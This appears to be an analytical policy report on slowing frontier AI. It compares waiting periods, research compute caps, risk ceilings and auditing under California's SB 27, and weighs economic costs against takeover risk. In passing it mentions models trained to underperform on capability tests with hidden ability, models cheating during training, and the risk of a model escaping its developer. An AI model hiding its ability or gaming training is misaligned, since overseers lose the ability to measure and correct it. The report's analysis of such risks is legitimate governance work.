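Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Another remedy is to define the rule by what a model can do. One version, in the AI Futures Project's August proposals, would prohibit using a model for AI research if it scores above a set level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, however much computing power went into it. This would require regular tests of internal models, and developers might train a model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch developers who did this, for example by training the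 model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

Research can also move outside the company. A developer could sell its newest model to a start-up that uses it to find better training methods, and later buy the start-up or its results. SB 27 would not make the start-up wait. A ban on buying such results would prevent some of this, but it could not stop ideas from spreading when researchers change jobs.

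### Checking how a developer uses its own model

A regulator can easily confirm when a model went on sale. A wait before research use is harder to enforce, because someone has to know what thousands of employees ask the model to do. Some of those requests will be hard to classify. For example, a researcher might ask the new model to write a program that detects cheating during training. The program makes the next model safer, but it probably also makes it more capable, because a model that cannot cheat has to learn the task.

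The AI Futures Project expects auditors to manage this with some practice. If the exceptions for safety work prove too easy to exploit, it would drop them and keep the newest models out of AI research altogether. It would also help that a company's own systems can log which model answered each request. Those logs would miss an engineer who used the public version at home, but that matters much less than a company running thousands of AI agents on its research, which would be hard to hide from an evaluator with an employee's access.

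SB 27 provides little of this at first. Developers would have to report how they divide their computing power, but independent checks of those reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the waiting requirement. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit. A developer that suspected its rivals of cheating could not find out whether they were, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms go back to racing in that situation. Anthropic already has some embedded evaluators of the kind described in Amodei's third principle, and such evaluators would fill the gap if they could report a breach to the regulator.

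### Fewer and larger releases

OpenAI has long defended frequent releases, which it calls iterative deployment, on the grounds that people adapt better to many small steps than to a few large ones. On this view, people find faults while the stakes are low, and developers learn from real use what no test would have shown them. At the current trend, each release raises the index by about 2.3 points if releases come every two months, and by 7 points if they come every six. A supermarket can more easily correct an ordering system that goes slightly wrong after a small upgrade than one that changes completely overnight.

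This is a good argument against holding finished models back while development continues. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, its customers went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The argument is much weaker against a waiting period before a model is used for research. Developers could still release every model as soon as it was ready, and if slower research stretched the gap between models from 153 days to 168, each step would come 15 days later but be no larger than before.

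Reviews before release are more of a problem, because if every release means 30 days of testing, a developer has a reason to save up three small improvements and submit them together. A regulator could avoid this by counting the total gain since the last model it reviewed. If a review were due after every 5 index points, and GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) had been the last model reviewed, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) without a new review, but GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) would have needed one. A developer could not escape review under this rule by splitting an advance into small releases, and doing so would not add review time.

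## Limits on research computing power and on capability gains

A waiting period restricts which model researchers may use. A regulator could also restrict how much computing power they get, how capable their models become, or how much risk their company runs.

### What a regulator could measure

A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to making models more capable. The developer records which chips ran which jobs, and an outside auditor checks the records. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a fixed share can allow a growing amount of research. Suppose a cap cuts research from 50 percent of a developer's computing power to 15 percent. If the developer's total computing power doubles every six months, its researchers will have as much computing power as before the cap in a little over ten months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and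 Development Deadlines*, adds that a capped developer could invest to restore its speed. The same percentage also allows a developer with twice as many chips to do twice as much research.

A limit on capability would apply to test results, such as a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Government testers or outside evaluators would need access to unreleased models. If a law let each developer's best score rise by 7 points a year, half the current trend, a one-point error would equal almost two months of permitted progress. Developers also cannot choose a model's score precisely in advance. Claude Fable 5.2 gained almost twice as many points as the trend implied, so a developer trying to comply could exceed the limit unless it tested the model repeatedly during training.

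An overall score can also hide gains in the skills that matter most, because a model could become much better at hacking or AI research while its average barely moved. The AI Futures Project suggests that the measure might focus on risky skills such as automating AI research, and would use the results mainly to adjust limits on computing power.

A risk ceiling is the most direct limit. In the AI Futures Project's example, each company may run at most a 1 percent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for an upcoming period, and the regulator would average their estimates. A company could comply by making its methods safer instead of slowing down.

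But nobody can check such estimates against past takeovers. Suppose five assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 5 percent. The average is 1.36 percent, which puts the company over the limit, but without the highest estimate the average would be 0.45 percent. Real disagreements are about as wide. The AI Futures Project's example assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, while Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use an estimate that nobody can disprove to punish a company it disliked.

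The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the combined risk over 18 months would be about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold enormously high, but doubts that companies could easily meet even that.

### Auditing how developers use their chips

Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan for a cap. The plan has four steps, beginning with disclosure.

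1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into those that advance capability and those that do not.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it did not count as capability research.
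4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Under the cap, any work that improves capability counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The cap would therefore cover the program that detects cheating during training, which was hard to classify under a waiting period. This makes the rule harder to exploit, but it discourages safety work that also makes models more useful.

The AI Futures Project's August proposals avoid some of the need to sort safety research from capability research. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. An auditor would then mainly check that the work had been published. A company that used the safety share for capability research would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefits. However, developers may keep their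 best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 percent. Safety research and the filters that catch misuse also get more. Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

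Disclosing how developers allocate computing power could be useful even without a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every rule for pacing AI depends on such disclosure, because a developer could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Disclosure would also give rivals some of the information they need for voluntary restraint, although a report on computing power shows a rival's effort rather than its progress.

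The reports have to be accurate, and a cap gives companies a reason to understate how much of their computing power goes to research. Executives might mislead the auditor, staff might mislead the executives, or people might classify doubtful cases in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to rely on when companies have this incentive. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a reported research share of 15 percent could really be 21 percent.

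### California's cap

SB 27, the California bill with a waiting period, would also cap research computing power. From April 2027, the largest developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Lifland and colleagues explain that from July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing power for safety. Mowshowitz reads this as allowing the office to limit how fast capabilities grow and even to set absolute limits on them. The office would therefore need staff who can interpret capability scores, as well as accountants who can check chip records.

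Lifland and colleagues find several problems in the drafting.

- The cap has the same exemption as the waiting period for models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. If research with those models does not count towards the cap, a developer can move work to them.
- The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. The same research can then appear as a larger or smaller share, and companies with many kinds of chip have the most freedom to find a favourable method.
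- Only spending on models above the 10²⁵ threshold counts towards the $1 billion that brings a developer under the law, so a company might stay outside it by reorganising its research.
- Research by start-ups that use a large developer's model does not count towards that developer's cap.

Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes monthly reports on computing power, but independent audits of the cap would start as late as those of the waiting period. The legislature could fix most of these problems by prescribing one method of counting and starting the audits when the cap takes effect. Choosing the percentage would be harder, because it depends on how much time a given cut in research would gain.

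### Why half the computing power does not double the time

In Gan's model of racing developers, the formula gives a period of 18 months at full speed, with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research.

Two things determine the speed of progress in the model: how much the current AI system helps with research, and the square root of the computing power spent on research. The help depends only on how capable the system is, so a slow developer gets the same help at each stage as a fast one, but later. Both therefore need the same total research effort to finish. Computing power doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. Setting the slow developer's total effort equal to the fast developer's gives

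exp(gT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^0.5 × (exp(18g) − 1)

Here T is the length of the period in months, x is the capped share, x₀ is the original 50 percent, and g is ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month. For a cap of 25 percent, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586, so T is ln 3.586 / g = 22.1 months.

| Share spent on capability research | Research speed, compared with no cap | Length of the period | Delay |
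|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18 months | – |
| 25% | 71% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 15% | 55% | 25.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 10% | 45% | 28.2 months | 10.2 months |
| 5% | 32% | 33.1 months | 15.1 months |

*The speeds compare developers whose models are equally capable at the same date.*

Halving the share less than doubles the time, for two reasons. First, experiments have diminishing returns, so half the computing power allows 71 percent of the speed. Second, computing power keeps growing. By month 18, the slower developer has done 71 percent of the necessary research. The rest would take another seven and a half months at the developer's average speed so far, but it takes only about four because the developer now has eight times as much computing power as at the start.

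The table also shows that the period is shorter if safety research improves capability. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave 5 percent for capability research, but the project assumes that the safety work advances capability as much as another 5 percent would. By Gan's formula, that shortens the period from 33 months to 28.

Gan assumes the square root, but other work gives it some support. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as depending on research computing power raised to the power 0.45 and labour raised to the power 0.55. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half after allowing for growth in researchers' computing power. If so, a cap on that computing power would be more effective than it would be under METR's estimate.

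A rule that slowed the growth of computing power would have a more lasting effect than a cap on the share. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. The result assumes that AI cannot set off an explosion of progress through better software alone, which is the danger that supporters of a cap worry about.

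### Seven months or a year

For a 15 percent cap, Gan's formula gives a delay of 7.4 months, while Dean and Larsen estimate a year. Much of the difference is because Dean and Larsen's example company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capability research before the cap, so the cap requires a larger cut. Raising the starting share in Gan's formula from 50 to 64 percent increases the delay to 9.1 months.

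The AI Futures Project, which published the proposal on its blog, also expects computing power to matter more. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5. With both changes, the delay is 10.6 months. A higher exponent is plausible once AI agents do most of the research, because the agents run on the same chips as the experiments, so a cap reduces research labour as well as the computing power available for experiments.

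The two estimates also start at different points. Dean and Larsen's cap would begin in January 2027, whereas Gan's period begins only when AI has automated machine-learning engineering. If that has not happened by then, the cap would also slow progress towards it. The estimates are therefore closer than they look, but both depend on assumptions about a period that nobody has observed.

### Overhang

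The growth in computing power that weakens a cap also creates an overhang, a build-up of computing power or know-how during a slowdown that allows a sudden jump afterwards. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a jump requires that the restriction end suddenly or fail, and that developers can then catch up with where they would have been without the restriction.

In Gan's model, an overhang can undo more than half of a pause. Suppose all developers stop capability research for the first 12 months and then return to 50 percent. They resume with four times as much computing power, so they finish the work in 11.2 months instead of 18, and the pause delays completion by only 5.2 months. A steady cap of 21 percent would achieve the same delay without stopping research.

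| Policy | End of the period | Time spent on the second half of the capability scale |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause, then no limit | 23.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Steady cap of 21 percent | 23.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Steady cap of 15 percent | 25.4 months | 3.5 months |

The last column matters because Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the second half of the scale. An early pause gives people less time in that half than no limit would. The steady caps do better, but less than one month of the 15 percent cap's 7.4-month delay falls in that half. The AI Futures Project likewise objects that a constant cap adds most of its delay while models are still fairly weak.

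*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against an early pause for similar reasons and prefers limits that a government can adjust as it learns when the critical period will come. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum combines a hard cap on research computing power with a progressive tax on use below the cap, and adds a limit on single training runs in case developers evade the cap. Raising the cap slowly also avoids the jump in capabilities that an overhang can cause when a limit is lifted suddenly.

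The strongest reply to the overhang objection is that safety knowledge also grows during a pause. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, developers pause for 12 months near the start of the period and move their research computing power to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 20 percent, even though they then return to full research and catch up quickly. It falls to 15 percent if they pause at the very start and afterwards use only as much computing power for research as they would have used without the pause. Because total computing power has quadrupled by then, this is an eighth of the total instead of half.

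The reply depends on whether lessons from weak models stay useful for strong ones. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete over the period, the gentler version of the pause lowers the risk by 44 percentage points instead of 60. The risk model also treats a given gain in capability as equally dangerous whether developers make it in a week or a month. If rushing makes the gain more dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk.

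Lifland points out that if a rule only delays training runs, researchers can keep accumulating better methods during the delay. They can then use those methods all at once in the next run, and others can steal them in the meantime. A cap on research compute limits this buildup because it also restricts the experiments that produce the methods.

Overhang is most serious for a long slowdown that might collapse, such as one based on an agreement between states. Forethought considers a plan that would pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power grew a hundredfold by 2033. If the agreement then broke down, an intelligence explosion could take two weeks instead of a year. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's work, a hundredfold increase would make research 10 times as fast, rather than 25 times as fast as Forethought has it, so the danger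 would be smaller but still serious. This is a stronger argument against letting idle computing power build up for years than against a one-year cap.

### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government may want to promise to keep the risk below a ceiling and the delay within a time limit, since a long delay could let a rival catch up. Gan asks when it can keep both promises. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

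In Gan's example, the total hazard from all developers may not exceed about 5 percent a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the hazard ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If safety research is as productive as he assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes almost three months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The period may last 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.

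If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the same work would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57 percent of the assumed productivity. That figure is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for developing the models.

Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. For the first 12 months, developers use all their computing power for safety. They then take the same path they would have taken at full speed, but use an eighth of their computing power for research and the rest for safety. At the 69 percent level, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent. Customers would get no service for two and a half years, so few governments would choose this version. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan does not know whether any policy can keep both promises.

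These percentages are illustrative, since they come from the AI Futures Project's judgements about the danger and how far regulation could reduce it. The trade-off does not depend on them. A research compute cap fixes how late each model arrives and lets the risk vary with how well safety research goes, while a risk ceiling fixes the danger and lets the delay vary. A government that announces only a ceiling has therefore not said how long a delay it would accept. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling that delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed would delay it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter.

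A regulator could also increase safety research without slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator that lets customers lose only a limited amount of service. In his model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point. When the limit on lost service is this tight, a cap on capability research therefore adds little, but few people who accept the model's assumptions would find a 51 percent risk acceptable.

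### Caps compared with waiting periods

A cap on research computing power slows research immediately, while a waiting period has little effect until new models greatly speed up research. According to Gan's formula, a 15 percent cap would delay a model that normally takes 153 days by about 100 days. A 90-day wait would delay it by 15 days if each new model speeds up research by 20 percent. The formula was designed for a later stage of AI development, so the figure for the cap is only a rough guide. The difference between the two delays shrinks as AI takes over more of the research.

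A waiting period therefore adds more time when models are highly capable. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable then because such models can help with safety research. Gan's simulations suggest the opposite. He adjusted each rule to delay development by at most a year, then compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
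|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Down 15 to 71 |
| Early pause, with research computing power moved to safety | Down 21 to 68 |
| Waiting period before research use | Between up 12 and down 36 |
| Risk ceiling | Between up 24 and down 74 |

The first two rules give good results most consistently because they move computing power into safety research early, so the findings protect every later model. A waiting period does not by itself add safety research, and it keeps people working longer with models that are already dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the waiting period raises the chance of catastrophe by 17 points and the minimum shares raise it by 5.

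Gan's results favour late delay if stronger models make safety research much more productive, or if the danger continues after the period ends. The choice between the rules therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn to control very capable models by studying weaker ones. A cap that starts soon is better if they can, while a waiting period looks better if they can learn only from models close to the dangerous ones.

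The two rules also have different loopholes. A capped developer can use its newest model for whatever research the cap allows, so a flawed model could still help build its successor. A waiting period prevents this for a time, but lets the developer use as many chips as it likes for research with older models. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. They think the two are close enough that supporters should push for whichever is more likely to pass.

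## What a slowdown would cost the economy

If AI improves more slowly, people wait longer for any benefits stronger models would bring, such as new drugs, scientific results and cheaper goods. Supporters of pacing acknowledge this drawback. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up medical research, and he gives AI's benefits as one reason to reject a pause. Opponents argue that slowing AI would do more harm than it prevents. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

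### Lost output and lost lives

An economy can recover from a delay in growth. If a limit delays AI-driven growth by a year, people lose some output each year until the economy catches up. The executives surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, or just under half a percent a year. In a $30 trillion economy, a one-year delay in all of that growth would cost about $140 billion a year.

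Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Delaying stronger AI by a year would lead to that many extra deaths only if the AI would quickly end nearly all disease and ageing. But if it led to drugs that prevented just 2 percent of deaths, a year's delay would still lead to more than a million extra deaths.

How much delaying AI would delay medicine depends on what limits medical progress. If a drug can enter trials as soon as an AI system finds it, patients get it a year later when the system finds it a year later. But suppose hospitals can test 50 drugs a year and 200 promising ones are already waiting. Finding more drugs a year later then changes little for about four years, unless the new ones are so much better that they are tested first.

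### New models and existing ones

Delaying a new model is different from taking away one that people already use. When the US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, customers lost a tool that some had built into their work. A cap on research computing power leaves existing models on sale, and could make them cheaper if developers move chips from research to serving customers. A review before release falls in between, because the model exists but nobody outside the company can benefit from it yet.

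Many companies have barely begun to use the models they can already buy. Yu and colleagues found that 18 percent of America's largest listed companies reported no use of AI in their 2025 annual reports. According to Census Bureau figures they cite, 35 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in any part of their business in late March 2026.

Whether this means slower progress would cost little depends on why firms are behind. Yu and colleagues give several reasons, including that companies are hard to reorganise and that models are still too inaccurate for many tasks. Suppose a supermarket chain needs three years to rebuild its ordering around AI, and today's models are good enough for the job. It loses nothing during that time if the next model comes a year late. Another chain has tried the same models and found that they make too many mistakes with fresh food. It is waiting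 for a better model that would save it $10 million a year, so a year's delay costs it $10 million. The two chains look alike in adoption figures because neither uses AI heavily yet.

Software companies would probably lose the most, since they put new models to work within weeks.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in an economics journal the following year, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should carry on until

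v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and need extra money less.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and the yearly risk is 1 percent. Then g/δ is 10, and society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

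- With a risk aversion of 1, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33 percent.
- With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years. Consumption grows by 57 percent, and the chance of extinction is 4 percent.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not start in either case.

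Jones also considers a one-time risk that people face when they adopt the technology. Adoption raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and may also halve the death rate from other causes, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
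| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Medical progress matters far more than wealth once risk aversion reaches 2. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because the model limits how much better off money can make people but not how much they can gain from longer lives.

These figures compare using AI with never using it, whereas pacing only delays it. Under the same formulas, a delay is much easier to justify. With a risk aversion of 2, a one-off risk of 2 percent and the economy growing at its usual 2 percent in the meantime, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 1.8 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay has to bring the risk below about 1.4 percent. In both cases, a year that makes AI no safer is a pure loss, so the value of a delay depends on what developers and governments do with the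 time. The assumed growth of 10 percent is also deliberately generous, and a smaller benefit would mean losing less by waiting.

### Learning before adopting

Waiting can also reveal whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may prove harmful. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. When the harm would exceed the new technology's benefits, a sector should switch only once

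αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector is stuck (η). The loss consists of the old technology's forgone output and the net damage from the new one. Here d is the damage, gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and ρ is the discount rate.

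Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that the technology is disastrous, so more sectors should switch to it. In the paper's example, this probability starts at 20 percent. If the technology is disastrous, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch away from it, and the damage is one to five times what they produce. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

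Although the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly overall, the formula implies that the safest sectors should adopt it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. Faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner if the possible damage is smaller than the benefits. The most dangerous sectors should wait longer, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

The long waits depend on the assumptions that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices little at first, and that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024) studies the same problem and, according to Li Gan, finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find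 harms while they can still limit the damage. As evidence that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation, Joshua Gans also cites a 35 percent fall in patenting of medical implants after a possible extension of product liability.

Acemoglu and Lensman make a better case for slowing the delegation of decisions to AI than for slowing its development. They find that firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and they suggest taxing its use or temporarily banning it in the sectors where it could do the most harm. Under such a ban, a supermarket could automate its milk orders immediately, while a power grid operator would have to wait. Slowing the release of every model would delay both. But sector rules would not address the risk of a model escaping from its developer's own computers, which limiting the pace of new models is also meant to reduce.

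### When delay itself costs lives

Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his warnings about human extinction, makes the most detailed argument against long delays. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore gives them longer lives than never launching it if

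(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below 97 percent. Bostrom remarks that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is as true as the opposite warning.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with none at all. When people can wait for safer AI, Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

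Here p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait. Roughly, waiting makes sense while another year of safety work reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year and could have been saved.

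| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 0.6 years |
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

*Waiting times calculated from Bostrom's formula. The falls are relative, so a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent becomes 18 percent.*

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow and need only be short if it is very fast. Most proposed limits on AI developers would delay AI progress by a few days to a year, so they are compatible with several of these cases.

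The best delay depends heavily on the assumptions. In the case in the middle of the table, where a 20 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value a year of life 3 percent less for each year they have to wait for it. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the best delay is almost 11 years, even without that discount.

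Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most by studying the actual system. This is closer to a waiting period for finished models than to an early cap on research. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, one that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, and a temporary halt may become a permanent ban.

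Häggström's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that the calculation ignores people who have not been born and assumes that those alive today care mostly about the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that anyone who wants to take such a gamble on behalf of humanity should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but thinks it may form part of a more plausible view.

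Giving future generations more weight can justify either more caution or less. In Jones's model, it lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Most people would reject that conclusion, which is a reason to doubt that such models can settle the matter.

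Waiting also affects some people more than others. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise finds that people with little money should accept larger risks to become richer. A government that adopts a limit could reduce this unfairness by spending more on medical research and access to existing models.

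### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A developer that wants to do more safety research has to take the computing power from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models. If the developer takes it from capability research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when that research is finished.

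Gan compares two sources of extra computing power for safety research, customers and capability research, to find which takes less value from customers for a given reduction in risk. At the start, as in his model of the race, safety research gets 5 percent of the computing power and customers get 45 percent. If Gan lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the 18-month period, safety's share can rise to about 15 percent and theirs falls to 35 percent. Taking the next unit from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But each percentage point taken from capability research also delays the end of the period by about three days.

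The better choice depends on what happens to the research chips afterwards.

| Can customers use the freed chips? | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | If capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, all of them at once | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| No | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the chips, finishing sooner is valuable to them, so they should give up some service now. If they can use none of them, delay does them little harm, so capability research should contribute. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5 percent of all computing power.

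The answer also changes if a developer already spends more than about 64 percent of its computing power on research. Cutting capability research then costs the economy less than cutting service to customers, even if customers could use every chip. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that goes to safety research and other internal uses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a cap on capability research would hurt customers less than it appears to. Cutting capability research also becomes the better option when society wants a larger reduction in risk, because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last.

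Gan's model contains no prices, so it allows a comparison of the two sources but not a dollar estimate of either. Its result for moderate sacrifices also holds when racing is assumed to be less dangerous. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, taking computing power from customers and using most of it early lowers the chance to 14 percent.

### Investors and lenders

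A slowdown would also hurt people who have lent money or bought shares expecting rapid AI progress. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also found that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

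Investors were nervous even without a legal limit on AI development. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November and ended about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

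How much a delay would hurt depends on whether borrowers need income from future models to pay their lenders. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6 percent to build a data centre, so it owes $600 million a year in interest. If existing models earn it $1.5 billion a year after running costs and the next model would add $500 million a year, a six-month delay costs it $250 million, but it can still pay its lenders. If it can't earn anything until the next model arrives, the same delay leaves it owing $300 million in interest with no income to pay it.

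A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer but does not destroy any data centres. The greater danger to everyone else is that companies fail to repay their debts and banks then lend less. A government can reduce that danger by announcing a limit well in advance and phasing it in. A research cap may also bring developers some revenue sooner, because they can sell the computing power they no longer use for research, although prices will fall if they all sell at once.

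The amount of borrowing is a weak reason to reject every limit. If the financial system cannot survive slower AI progress than expected, a technical setback or an electricity shortage also endangers it. But a surprise costs more as debt grows, so if governments expect to need a limit eventually, announcing it early costs less.

### Smaller developers and the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November proposals. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz among the critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

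24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a more specific complaint that Sacks had made in October about a draft bill written by Anthropic. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected to the bill's definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

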